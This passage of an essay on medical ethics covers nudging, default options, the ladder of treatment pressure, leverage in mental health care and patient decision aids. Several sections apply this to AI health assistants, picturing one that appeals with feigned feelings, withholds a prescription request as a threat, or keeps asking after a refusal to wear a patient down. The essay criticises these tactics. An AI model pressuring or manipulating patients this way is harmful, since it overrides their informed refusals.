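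Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, then tested the presumptive opening on parents with negative attitudes to vaccines, the group that matters most here. Clinicians at 12 of 24 clinics learned to open presumptively and to switch to motivational interviewing if a parent resisted. By 19 months of age, 22.2% of the 586 children at these clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 18.2% of the 351 at the other clinics. The difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between the clinics and families. In Washington State, the trained clinics did significantly better (30.0% against 17.0%), but in Colorado they did slightly worse. The researchers did not plan the state comparison in advance, so the Washington result needs repeating.

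One explanation for the disappointing result is that parents with doubts often don't voice them. *Recognising and Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy That Is Not Always Directly Voiced*, a commentary published in 2026, points out that a hesitant parent may ask whether a vaccine could wait a few months, and the clinician may answer the question about timing without starting motivational interviewing. If so, a parent may go along with the appointment after a presumptive opening but still have doubts. According to *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy*, Julie Leask and colleagues raised a similar worry about the early studies, that the approach could encourage acquiescence, damage trust and end in fewer vaccinations.

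Parents presumably want their child not to catch measles, and vaccination directly serves that goal. A presumptive opening, which assumes the parent will agree to vaccinate, is therefore easier to justify than a pre-checked box on an advance directive, where patients differ over what a good outcome is. The clear goal also makes it odd to leave the recommendation implicit. A clinician could say, "Sara is due for two vaccines today, and I recommend them both," which keeps the advice and gives the parent something to question.

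### Do patients without fixed preferences lose anything?

Defenders of defaults can make a good case from these trials. Few people have thought much about feeding tubes before someone hands them a form, and Halpern and colleagues argue that patients construct a preference when asked for one. On this view, there was no settled wish for the default to override. People who do have strong wishes can override the default. For example, when the government's drug insurance for older Americans came with a standard deductible of $250, most chose plans without one. Patients in all three groups of the 2013 trial were also equally satisfied with their planning, at more than 4.5 out of 5. Leaving the form blank is not neutral either, since a patient who writes nothing down tends to get life-extending care.

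If patients are equally satisfied with a form that steers them towards living longer and one that steers them towards comfort, their satisfaction can't show which form is better for them, so it supports default options less than it seems to. Somebody has to decide which box to mark in advance, and when patients' own preferences are unsettled, that decision-maker's view of a good death shapes what they choose.

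In *A Qualitative Study on Nudging and Palliative Care* (De Panfilis, Peruselli and colleagues, 2021), seven palliative care professionals at an Italian cancer hospital raised concerns about nudging in a focus group. One feared leading patients "towards an end of their life that is my end of life". Another said that nudging presents itself as serving the patient's best interest but can turn into "pure paternalism". They admitted that it is hard not to nudge in practice. They also agreed with defenders of nudging that patients often can't connect their values to the choices in front of them, and that patients with strong wishes don't give way. But in their experience, people who get support in the conversation become able to express what matters to them, so they concluded that the right response to an unformed preference is to help the patient form it.

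The views of seven colleagues from one hospital, who had read articles on nudging beforehand, can't establish how common the objection is. But the objection is strong, and *Beneficent Persuasion* contains a version of it, arguing that doctors should not steer patients when a decision depends on weighing different values. By that rule, a pre-marked box on an advance directive is hard to justify. An unmarked form discussed with a clinician also offsets the influence of routine care, without choosing for the patient, so the need to offset that influence is a weak defense of the comfort default.

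Encouraging patients to deliberate does not guarantee that their choices will reflect their values either. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a trial in which researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and made others answer on instinct. The two groups chose much the same treatments. Either the patients' first answers already reflected their values, or thinking harder on their own did not help them apply those values. The Italian clinicians were describing a conversation with someone trained to have it, rather than patients deliberating on their own.

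Defaults raise a further problem when they take the place of explicit consent. According to *Behavioral Architecture In Health Care* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2020), donation rates rose by 16% to 30% in countries that changed organ donation from opt-in to opt-out. An American expert committee nevertheless advised against the change because it thought the conditions for an ethical system of presumed consent were lacking. The San Francisco patients, by contrast, were told they would be tested and could refuse on the spot.

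### Defaults that an AI assistant sets

None of these trials tested a default in a conversation with an AI health assistant. Parikh and colleagues' trial came closest, because software chose the patients and started the referral. But research staff checked each record, a clinician could stop the process, and a nurse asked the patient. When the woman who refused the blood thinner opens a chatbot on her way home, none of these people are involved, and nothing on the screen is labelled as a default.

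Suppose a patient asks what she can do about her risk of stroke. The assistant has to list something first, and Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to choose the first option. They point out that Five Wishes, a widely used American advance directive, puts the wish for life support first in all three of its medical scenarios. If the assistant lists the anticoagulant first because it is the recommended treatment, it can tell her so, which makes the recommendation implied by the order explicit. It should also list making no change as an option.

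The assistant might then draft a message to her doctor asking to start the drug. Whether this is a default depends on what happens if she does nothing. If the message is sent only when she presses "send", the draft has just made one option easier, much like the blood pressure monitor in the post. If the assistant books an appointment that stands unless she cancels it, the appointment is the default. Even with a draft, if the assistant writes a request for a prescription instead of a request to discuss her options, it has already made the decision, and she may not bother to rewrite the message.

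A reminder that stays on until a patient finds the setting to turn it off relies on her inertia every day. This suits a patient who has decided to take a tablet but keeps forgetting. If she has refused the tablet, the reminders continue only because she has not turned them off.

Hospitals use defaults partly because staff forget to ask or don't have time. There is less reason for an AI assistant to use them, because it can easily ask, "Would you like me to write to your doctor, and what should I say?" In San Francisco, a plain question produced about half the gain of the opt-out sentence, and all the additional patients had said yes.

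A company could also test different defaults and keep the one that led the most users to book, which is roughly the result that a trial counting only uptake would favor. To learn whether a default served users, the company would have to contact them some weeks later, tell them what the assistant had set up, and ask them to choose again with no option preselected.

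## When does persuasion become pressure?

Once a patient has refused a tablet, daily reminders to take it become pressure to change her mind rather than a memory aid, even if every message is polite and true. Mental health care has the most developed account of where persuasion becomes pressure, because its staff often treat people who refuse treatment, can sometimes overrule them, and may influence whether they get housing.

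### Five kinds of treatment pressure

The psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum set out the standard account in 2008. They arranged the ways of getting a reluctant patient to accept treatment as a ladder and argued that each step up needs a stronger justification. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, a later article that criticises the ladder, also supplies several of these examples:

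| Rung | What the clinician does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives reasons | A psychiatrist tells a man who has started hearing voices again that she doesn't think he will get better at home |
| Interpersonal leverage | Lets the patient know that her own feelings towards him depend on his choice | A psychiatrist says he will be very disappointed if a patient misses group therapy |
| Inducement | Offers something extra in return for agreement | A nurse offers a coffee or a walk if the patient takes his medicine |
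| Threat | Says the patient will lose something she is entitled to unless she agrees | A doctor tells a patient who came in voluntarily that she can't leave until she takes her tablets |
| Compulsion | Treats the patient without consent, under legal powers | Staff inject a patient whom they are lawfully detaining |

Szmukler and Appelbaum call only certain threats "coercion". In *Persuasion or coercion?*, 227 mental health professionals in nine countries discussed examples from the ladder and disagreed about which to call coercion. Staff interviewed for *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* saw no problem with small inducements such as a coffee or an extra cigarette, but thought it very problematic to use support or treatment itself as the reward. Some also worried that appeals to the relationship could become blackmail.

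### Offers, threats and what the patient is owed

Whether a clinician offers an inducement or makes a threat, he tells the patient what will follow if she agrees or refuses. To distinguish the two, Szmukler and Appelbaum use the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's idea of a *moral baseline*, the position the patient would be in if the clinician treated her as he ought to. The clinician has made a threat if refusing would leave her below that baseline, and an inducement otherwise.

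Suppose a doctor says, "Take your medication, or you can't leave the hospital." This is a threat to a voluntary patient, who has a right to leave, but an offer to a patient whom a court has committed for six weeks and who may leave early if she takes the medication.

For Wertheimer, a threat is coercive only if it leaves the person no reasonable alternative, as "Your money or your life" does. A robber who threatens to eat the cashier's sandwich unless she hands over the money in the till is doing wrong, but he isn't coercing her, because she could reasonably refuse and lose the sandwich.

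Housing shows how much depends on the baseline. Dunn, Sinclair and colleagues, in *The use of leverage in community mental health*, discuss Jack, a 24-year-old with schizophrenia who lives with his parents. Cannabis makes his symptoms worse, and his parents find his aggressive behaviour hard to cope with. His mental health team says it will help him get a flat if he stops using cannabis. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on what the team already owes him:

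- Suppose the team ought to help him move anyway, for his own good and his parents' safety. The baseline is then that Jack gets help whether or not he uses cannabis. Refusing leaves him below it, so the team is threatening him. It should just help him find the flat.
- Suppose instead that his parents are in no danger and Jack has never asked to move, so the team has no duty to find him a flat. The baseline is then his room at his parents' house. Refusing leaves him there, so the team has made an offer, though Dunn and colleagues think that it would then have no reason to make one.

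In both versions, Jack hears the same sentence and stays in the same bedroom if he refuses. People who disagree about what mental health services owe their patients will therefore disagree about whether the team threatened him. An earlier article, *Threats and offers in community mental healthcare* (2012), argues that the professionals' duties of care settle this question, and that threatening to neglect those duties is wrong however much good the treatment would do.

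The baseline test looks only at what the clinician proposes, and *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* argues that this misses too much. In its main example, a man called Alex, whom hospitals have detained before, agrees to see a psychiatrist but wants to go home. A bench with restraining straps stands in the room, and a security guard sits outside the door. The psychiatrist has no legal grounds to keep him, and she only gives him reasons to stay. Alex agrees because he thinks the guard will stop him from leaving. On Szmukler and Appelbaum's account she has merely persuaded him. The article counts this as coercion because it meets four conditions:

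1. The clinician proposes that the patient do something.
2. The patient believes that the clinician will make him worse off than the moral baseline if he refuses.
3. The circumstances justify this belief, even if it is false.
4. Given the belief, it is understandable that he thinks he has no reasonable alternative.

The article accepts that a psychiatrist can therefore coerce a patient without knowing it. It cites two studies in which nurses said they had used only persuasion in more than half of the cases where patients reported coercion. It also accepts that a clinician who could not have known may have an excuse. So the four conditions are more useful for deciding what a clinic should change, such as moving the bench, than for deciding whom to blame.

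### How common leverage is

In the research on community care, *leverage* has a narrower meaning than on the ladder. Dunn and colleagues say that it needs a specific lever, such as housing, a condition that someone attaches to it, and a person whom the patient believes has the power to carry the condition out. Hotzy and Jaeger (2016), in *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment*, collected surveys that asked patients whether anyone had ever used such a lever on them. The American survey, led by John Monahan, covered five cities in different states and reported each separately, so its figures are ranges:

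| Share of patients reporting leverage | United States (1,011 patients) | England (417 patients) | Switzerland (187 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 44–59% | 35% | 29% |
| Housing | 23–40% | 24% | 19% |
| Criminal justice, such as dropping a charge | 15–30% | 15% | 11% |
| Money | 7–19% | 2% | 3% |

The totals aren't exactly comparable, because the American one includes court-ordered outpatient treatment and the European ones include access to children. The surveys also rely on patients' memories, and staff might describe some of the same conversations differently. Even so, leverage is clearly common in all three countries. It is probably rarer in Europe partly because more patients there have a right to housing and benefits, which makes it harder to attach conditions to either.

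People other than clinicians also use leverage. When American patients reported pressure over housing, the landlord had applied it in 43% of cases and a mental health professional in 29%. Staff at supported housing in Pennsylvania reported that 59% of residents who refused their medication and then became ill again had lost their places. Patients interviewed for *Leverage and other informal pressures in community psychiatry in England* (Canvin, Rugkåsa and colleagues, 2013) described pressure both to accept treatment and to "stay well", some of it from their own families and friends.

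Many patients don't object to leverage in itself. Between 55% and 69% of the American patients thought it fair, and between 48% and 60% thought it effective. In Switzerland, approval ranged from 34% for leverage through children to 70% for leverage through the courts. Patients who felt more coerced were less likely to think leverage worked. In San Francisco, those who felt more coerced took their medication more regularly, but Hotzy and Jaeger warn that such gains may come with lower satisfaction with treatment.

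Patients can also feel pressure that nobody intends. In a London study cited in *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, two-thirds of the patients who had entered a psychiatric hospital voluntarily weren't sure whether they were free to leave. Such a patient may hear a doctor's ordinary advice as an order.

### Whether stronger pressure works

The studies that Hotzy and Jaeger reviewed were all surveys or interviews, not experiments, so they can't show whether leverage improves anyone's health. Researchers have tested compulsion more thoroughly. In England and Wales, a community treatment order lets a psychiatrist discharge a detained patient on conditions such as taking medication. If necessary, the psychiatrist can recall the patient to hospital for up to 72 hours, but nobody may give the medication by force outside hospital.

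Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, randomly assigned 336 patients with psychosis to either a community treatment order or an older arrangement, a short period of leave from hospital. The initial supervision lasted a median of 183 days for patients on orders and eight days for those on leave, though clinicians saw both groups about equally often. Among the 333 patients who remained in the trial, 36% of each group had been readmitted after a year. The relative risk was 1.0, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.33, so the orders could have prevented up to a quarter of readmissions or added up to a third. Symptoms and social functioning did not differ between the groups.

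In *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, Curtis (2014) objected that the trial had recruited patients who were unlikely to benefit and that its psychiatrists probably did not use their powers assertively. In addition, 35 patients assigned to an order never went onto one, and 40 assigned to leave were moved onto an order. This would make a real difference harder to detect, though Burns and colleagues found similar results when they excluded these patients.

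Later studies have not shown that community treatment orders reduce time in hospital. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 41 studies that found no consistent evidence of fewer readmissions or shorter stays. *Factors influencing the outcomes of Community Treatment Orders* (Bull, Sara and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,506 people discharged on orders in New South Wales with 9,761 similar people who accepted care voluntarily. Those on orders were about as likely to return to hospital within a year (odds ratio 1.06) and spent more days there. The records did not show how ill people were, so the extra days may only mean that psychiatrists put sicker patients on orders.

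Bull and colleagues suggest that the orders may help people with schizophrenia and similar psychoses, because among people on orders, these patients had lower odds of readmission than those with other diagnoses (odds ratio 0.67). But they did not compare these patients with similar patients who had no order. People with such psychoses also had lower odds of readmission across the whole sample (0.72), so the diagnosis may explain most of the difference.

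*Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* reports that some patients prefer an order to a long hospital stay, and suggests that any benefit may come from the duty the order places on services to follow up with the patient. If so, services could provide the follow-up without compelling anyone. The evidence on court-ordered drug or alcohol treatment is no better. *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders* reviewed 11 studies of 4,643 people, none of which reported on quality of life or overall functioning.

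Money is a milder form of pressure and can change a single choice, as when ten dollars raised acceptance of HIV tests in San Francisco. Paying people to take antipsychotic drugs for years raises harder questions. Hotzy and Jaeger summarise focus groups in which British professionals and patients worried about the effect on the therapeutic relationship and about who would be responsible if the drug did long-term harm. Dunn and colleagues add a problem of fairness, since patients who already take their medication get nothing.

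### The same ladder for an AI health assistant

Giving reasons is the same act whether a doctor or an AI assistant does it. An assistant differs from a clinician in the stronger forms of pressure it can use, because it has no feelings to withdraw, cannot lock a patient in a ward, and can usually offer only what its operator allows.

An assistant would be using interpersonal leverage if it wrote "I'd be sad if you skipped your tablets." Some of the staff in *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* use such appeals only with patients who have come to trust them, and others think it wrong to use the relationship as leverage at all. Coming from an assistant, the sentence would also be misleading if the assistant would not feel sad. The appeal could still work, especially on children, who form one-sided attachments to conversational AI, according to Allen and colleagues.

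An AI health assistant could offer points, badges or a discount as inducements. To make a threat, it would have to put at risk something that the user is entitled to. If a clinic's assistant won't request a repeat prescription for a patient's blood pressure tablets until she has sat through a video about blood thinners, it is withholding a service that the clinic owes her. By the baseline test this is a threat, even if the clinic calls the video "part of the process". An assistant cannot detain anyone, but it can send a record of a patient's refusal to people who can.

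### Asking again after a refusal

Allen and colleagues warn that an assistant could keep asking after an informed refusal until the patient gives in "through persistence rather than reason". They conclude that this would probably be coercion.

Persuasion can become pressure through repetition, whether it comes from a person or an AI assistant. In *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion*, some staff in child psychiatry wards said they repeat their attempts at persuasion over time to wear down a patient's resistance. Ward staff see their patients every day, and an AI assistant could be just as persistent with anyone at home.

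Persistence can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the woman who refused the blood thinner never changes her view of it, but each time she is asked, there is a 3% chance that she is tired or worried enough to say yes. A doctor who asks her at two appointments has about a 6% chance of getting a yes. An assistant that asks every evening for a month has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.97³⁰). These figures assume that one answer doesn't affect the next. In practice, the questions might irritate her into refusing more firmly, or exhaust her into agreeing sooner. But an assistant that keeps asking after every no and stops at the first yes will tend to get a yes, whatever she thinks of the drug.

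Whether this is coercion is less clear. Allen and colleagues define coercion as the use of threats or force to override a person's choice, and a thirtieth polite question is neither. Their conclusion could still be defended if the woman is entitled to have her refusal accepted. Each further message then leaves her slightly worse off than she is entitled to be, and she can stop the messages by agreeing, which gives them the form of a threat. But she can also stop them by muting the app, so they are closer to the robber and the sandwich than to "your money or your life". They would be more serious if she couldn't mute it, for instance because the app was her only way to reach the clinic.

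The four conditions in *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* also give Allen and colleagues' verdict more support in a hospital than on a private phone. A woman chatting to a general assistant on her own phone has little reason to believe that it will do anything to her if she refuses, so the third condition is not met. For the young patients Allen and colleagues have in mind, refusing may have consequences. In England and Wales, parents or a court may override a competent young person's refusal, and the system Allen and colleagues propose would record refusals and hesitations for the clinical team. A 15-year-old who knows this might reasonably fear that every further "no" will count against her. A careful court hearing may be no worse than she is entitled to expect. But if she has reason to fear that staff will take her less seriously or give her worse care, the prompts could be coercive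 even if every message is kind.

When an AI health assistant wears a patient down with repeated messages on her private phone, *manipulation* is usually a better word than *coercion*. Allen and colleagues use it for influence that works by managing information or exploiting psychological weaknesses, and wearing someone down exploits her tiredness. Ending coercion requires removing the threat or the patient's reason to fear one, whereas ending this kind of manipulation requires limiting how often the assistant asks, since the thirtieth message may be as true and gentle as the first.

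Asking again after a patient refuses a treatment is sometimes acceptable. A patient who refused a drug because of a side effect may want to hear about one that doesn't cause it. A family doctor can also ask whether they can talk again next month, and has the patient's permission if she says yes. An AI assistant could ask the same question when a patient refuses, and keep to her answer. Without her permission, it would need something new to tell her before raising the treatment again, such as a change in her health or in the evidence.

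### When an insurer or an employer holds the lever

A general chatbot usually has no lever, but the organisation that provides it may have one. Suppose the woman's health insurer gives its customers an assistant that recommends the blood thinner and tells her that her premium will be $360 a month if she takes it and $400 if she doesn't. This has all the features of leverage that Dunn and colleagues list, because the premium is the lever, its amount depends on her choice, and the insurer has the power to charge it.

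Whether the insurer is making an offer or a threat depends, as it did for Jack, on what she is owed. If $400 is a fair price for her cover, the insurer is offering a discount, but if she is entitled to the same cover for $360 whatever she decides about the drug, it is threatening her with a surcharge. An insurer could make the surcharge look like a discount by first raising everybody's price to $400, but it would still be a threat, because the baseline is what she ought to pay, not what she paid last month. The insurer might reply that it is only passing on the money it saves when customers have fewer strokes. That would be a good answer if the savings are real and other customers don't pay for the discount.

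Dunn and colleagues argue that leverage of this kind restricts a person's liberty but leaves her autonomy intact, because she can still decide between the options and may even have to think harder about what she values. That is plausible for someone who can easily afford the extra $40. Someone who can't may have to choose on price, without ever weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed.

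An assistant's power to affect something a person needs can put pressure on that person even if the assistant never mentions it. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* describes Mika, a patient with bipolar disorder who needs a place in assisted living. Her psychiatrist, who will write the report that decides her application, says he would be disappointed if she missed a therapy session, and she goes because she fears a bad report. If a support worker with no say in the report had said the same thing, she could have missed the session and only disappointed him. An assistant that reports to an employer is in the psychiatrist's position. If it tells an employee that she should lose weight, she may reasonably wonder who else will learn that she declined, even if the company has no plans to use the information.

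The article advises professionals to tell patients explicitly that refusing treatment will bring no disadvantage beyond the effects of going without it. An assistant can say this too, but it will be true only if the employer or insurer cannot penalise a refusal, for example because it never receives the record of the conversation.

Tying a benefit to following the assistant's advice also makes the assistant's mistakes expensive for the user. Suppose the woman's own doctor later finds that she has a high risk of bleeding and advises against the drug, but the insurer's assistant, which doesn't have the new test result, keeps recommending it. She would then have to pay $40 more a month to follow her doctor's advice.

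## Can balanced information take the place of persuasion?

A doctor who argues, frames information in a particular way or books a scan in advance already has a choice in mind for the patient. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website about one medical decision, and its makers try not to favor any choice. It sets out the options, their odds and the values at stake, and leaves the decision to the reader. If patients who use aids usually decide well, clinicians have much less reason to persuade them, and an AI health assistant might only need to inform.

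### What makes an aid balanced

Since 2006, an international group of researchers, clinicians and patients has published criteria for these aids, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS). Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, describe the current version, on which 202 people from 26 countries voted in two rounds. A policy brief by Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, lists the criteria. These are the main ones:

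| Type | Number | What the aid should do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying (without these it is not a decision aid) | 7 | Name the condition, the decision and the intended readers; list the options, including making no change where relevant; describe benefits and harms; ask readers which of these matter most to them, or describe what living with the results is like |
| Essential (to avoid biasing readers) | 10 | Use the best available evidence; present the options in a balanced way; name the funder, the sources, the date and the plan for updates; for screening, explain that a test can find disease that would never have caused trouble |
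| Enhancing (desirable) | 54 | Give both survival and death rates; use the same denominator and time span throughout; describe uncertainty; take no money from anyone who gains from the reader's choice |

The standards are stricter about disclosing funding than about who provides it. An aid must state who paid for it, but the funder can have a commercial interest in the subject. If a company that sells a screening test pays for an aid about screening, the aid can still meet every essential criterion as long as it names the company and its content is balanced.

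*Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) defines balanced information as complete, transparent and unbiased information about the condition and all relevant options, which does not favour one option over another. It must also help readers focus on the important points. Developers have usually tested for balance by asking readers whether an aid is balanced. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (2013) found ten studies that asked at least ten people, and the share who thought the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. Aids that showed the options side by side scored best. Readers can notice a slanted tone, but they are unlikely to notice that an option they have never heard of is missing, so good ratings do not show that an aid is complete.

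### An aid for bowel cancer screening

*Providing Quantitative Information and a Nudge to Undergo Stool Testing* (2017) describes an aid that Schwartz, Perkins and colleagues wrote for patients aged 50 to 75 who were due for bowel cancer screening at clinics in Indiana. Patients clicked through it on a laptop while a recorded voice explained the slides. The aid began with a six-minute film about the disease and the tests, then gave the pros and cons of the two most common tests in four slides. Colonoscopy gives the fullest view of the bowel and people need it only every ten years, but the preparation is unpleasant and the procedure can cause bleeding or a tear. People can do the stool test at home, but they have to repeat it every year. It also misses more cancers, and anyone who tests positive needs a colonoscopy.

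Six more slides gave the numbers, using rows of icons and a bar chart. Without screening, about 60 in 1,000 people at average risk get bowel cancer during their lives. The aid also gave these figures:

| Out of 1,000 people | No screening | Stool test every year | Colonoscopy every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die of bowel cancer during their lives | 30 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Test positive, each time they take the test | – | 50 | – |
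| Have a serious complication from a colonoscopy | – | – | 1 to 2 |

A reader can see at once that the easier test prevents nearly as many deaths as colonoscopy. The figures are about 24 and 25 deaths per 1,000 people, according to a computer model that assumes people keep up with their screening.

But the deaths are counted over a lifetime, while the 50 positive results come from a single round of testing. Someone who takes the stool test every year for 25 years, with a 5% chance of a positive result each time, has about a 72% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁵). The true figure is probably lower, because each year's result is not independent of the last. Even so, a patient who picks the stool test to avoid a colonoscopy may well end up having one, and the aid's numbers make this hard to see. The standards list using one time span for every outcome as desirable but not essential.

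### What the trials found

The main summary of the evidence is a review from Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical research. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and covered 71 decisions. The trials compared the decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, material on another subject or nothing.

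| Outcome | Result with an aid, compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's own values (0 to 100) | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
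| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |
| Choice that matches the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |

Feeling uninformed and feeling unclear about one's values are two parts of *decisional conflict*, a standard measure of how unsure people feel about a choice.

There is strong evidence that decision aids increase people's knowledge and make them feel readier to decide. The case against persuasion depends most on whether aids help patients make choices that match their values, and the evidence for that is weaker. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* reports only moderate confidence in this effect in its plain-language summary, because so few of the trials provided results. The estimated improvement is also relative, a risk ratio of 1.75. If 20 in 100 patients make a choice that matches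 their values under usual care, an aid would raise this to 35. If 50 do, it would rise to about 88.

The review's summary gives no overall figure for the options people chose. Such a figure would mean little across 71 decisions, because a good decision aid should lead fewer patients to choose an operation that surgeons have been overselling, and more to choose a test they had never heard of.

The aids' advantage also depends on how well patients would be informed without them. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients' decisional conflict fell from about 57 to 10 points after counselling alone and from 43 to 9 after counselling with an aid. After adjustment, the aid made no difference to patients, though only 23 patients used it. In a trial reported in *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*,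 women with the aid and women with good standard care felt equally well informed. Two similar trials also found no difference in decisional conflict. Aids may therefore be most useful to people whose clinicians explain little.

Comparing an aid with usual care can't show whether it does better than a doctor who argues well. An aid might be enough for the woman who refused the blood thinner if she has simply overestimated her risk of a bleed. It would probably do less for Horace Johnson, who wants to live but believes that his gangrenous toe will heal by itself. He could read that most people in his condition die without surgery and still think he is an exception, and somebody would have to ask him why.

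### Why clinics seldom use them

Trials only weakly support the usual excuse for not using decision aids, which is lack of time. The 2024 Cochrane review found that consultations were 1.5 minutes longer when the clinician and patient went through an aid together. When patients used the aid beforehand, the length did not change significantly, although only five trials with 420 people measured this. But a minute and a half per patient adds up over a full clinic, and many doctors no longer control their own schedules. In the 1980s, 80% of American physicians worked in practices of ten or fewer doctors, and most of those were in private practice. By 2024, only 42% of physicians were in private practice.

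Michael Millenson's opinion piece *As Shared Decision-Making Ails, AI May Save This Human Interaction*, which gives these figures, puts more weight on how doctors see themselves. Millenson cites a review of cancer care in which physicians saw making the decision as part of their professional identity and feared losing it. Oncologists were less open to sharing a decision when a patient resisted their advice, which is when an aid would be most useful. *Research progress and implications of the application of large language model*, a review of shared decision-making in China, lists other obstacles, including patients' habit of accepting advice passively, a lack of standardised tools, and payment systems that give clinicians little reason to spend the time.

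### When an unbalanced aid might be more ethical

Some ethicists think that even a perfectly balanced aid can be the wrong one to give a patient. Blumenthal-Barby, Cantor and colleagues (2013), in *Decision Aids*, argue that its designers should sometimes nudge readers towards an option. A summary from Blumenthal-Barby's university, Baylor College of Medicine's *'Nudge' can be ethical choice*, describes their three cases:

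- **Early prostate cancer.** Some men can reasonably choose active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and hold off on surgery or radiation. Many doctors do not offer this or say little about it, so an aid could give it extra prominence.
- **Bowel cancer screening.** Guidelines recommended that people aged 50 to 75 have one of four kinds of test. An aid could compare the four evenly and leave out the fifth option, which is no screening at all.
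- **Blood clots in a deep vein.** For most patients, warfarin tablets and heparin injections work equally well, but warfarin requires dietary restrictions and frequent blood tests. An aid could ask the patient which burdens matter most to her and then encourage the treatment that fits.

The reasoning behind the first case is that patients already favour one option when they come to a decision aid. A man whose surgeon has spent twenty minutes discussing surgery and one discussing surveillance already leans towards surgery. An aid that gives both options equal space may not change that, whereas one that favours surveillance could bring him back to the middle.

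This is a good argument against assuming that a balanced leaflet gives a patient a balanced view. But much of the problem in the prostate case is that men have not heard of surveillance, and any complete aid would tell them about it. A tilted aid would also overcorrect for a man whose surgeon had explained surveillance well, and its designers can't know which surgeon he saw. The clot case is easier to accept because the encouragement follows from the patient's own answers. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, by Bansback, Li and colleagues, describes a similar computer application, meant to reduce the mistakes that stop informed patients from choosing the option closest to their values.

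Bowel screening is the hardest of the three cases. Supporters of leaving out the option of no screening say that patients can always decline, so a decision aid need not suggest it, and that presenting it as a serious choice may discourage people who would benefit from screening. Opponents reply that screening lowers a person's chance of dying of the disease by only a few percentage points, which some people may not think worth the trouble.

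*Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?* (Griffith, Fichter et al., 2008) compared two versions of a 35-minute video. One included a doctor who had chosen to be screened and a health researcher who had decided against it, saying "that small change is just not worth it to me". The other left both men out. The 57 people who saw the men thought the video slightly less biased towards screening than the 49 who didn't, but they also found it less clear and rated it lower overall, and their interest in screening was no lower. Only 16% of each group called the video balanced. The study did not assign people at random, and 72% of participants were already up to date with screening, so it can't show how the researcher's story would affect someone who was undecided.

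The story also shows that hearing both sides doesn't guarantee accurate information. The researcher said that screening cuts the risk in half at best, but in the Indiana aid's figures, deaths fall by four-fifths, from 30 per 1,000 without screening to 6 per 1,000 among people who keep up with the tests. The no-screening column in that aid is the best argument for being screened, so an aid that left it out to encourage screening would omit the evidence that best supports it.

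Schwartz and colleagues gave all 213 patients the basic film and slides, then randomly assigned them to see the numbers, a nudge, both or neither. The nudge told patients that "many people" who are unsure choose the stool test and called it "perfectly reasonable". Six months later, patients who had seen the numbers were more likely to have had a screening test (p = 0.012), while the nudge had no significant effect. The nudge made people think they were more likely to get bowel cancer, although it contained no information about that risk. This was a pilot study, and the effect of the numbers would not be significant after a strict correction for the five main outcomes. The bar chart may also have worked partly like a relative figure, since the bar for no screening set the scale. Still, the trial gives no reason to think that plain numbers put people off a beneficial test.

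Defenders of balance reply that designers can correct a common misconception in a separate part of the aid without biasing the comparison. Where the evidence clearly favours one option, *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* suggests building a different tool that openly encourages people to choose that option, and calling the tool a "health promotion tool". An aid can also describe the consequences of doing nothing without presenting it as a reasonable choice. The reviewers admit that nobody has shown that balance alone can overcome patients' existing biases, and that some influence is hard to avoid. Blumenthal-Barby was one of the reviewers, and Robert Volk, who co-wrote the case for nudging, later helped to lead the work on IPDAS 5.0.

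A separate label for persuasive tools is useful because patients expect a decision aid not to take sides, and the label tells them when to expect otherwise. Designers do not always use it. *Persuasive Interventions for Controversial Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2017) uses the term "decision aids" for tools that its researchers designed to help patients trust and accept contested official advice on prostate and breast screening.

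### Decision aids that can hold a conversation

A fixed decision aid cannot answer a question its writers did not expect, and most decisions patients face have no such aid. Language models could fill both gaps, but researchers have barely begun to test this. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a review of studies on health communication, includes 33 that used language models for consultation and advice, but only five that used them for shared decision-making.

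Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose a system for patients' consent in general, much like the one in the case of Emily, the young gymnast, in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*. The patient talks to it at home between two consultations, and her doctor uses its report to clear up anything she has not understood before confirming her consent. Allen and colleagues expect patients to ask a machine the "trivial" questions that they would not take to a busy doctor. The system could also help a patient make her values more precise. Someone who says she wants to stay independent may not know whether she means living alone, driving or managing her own medicines, and treatments can affect these differently.

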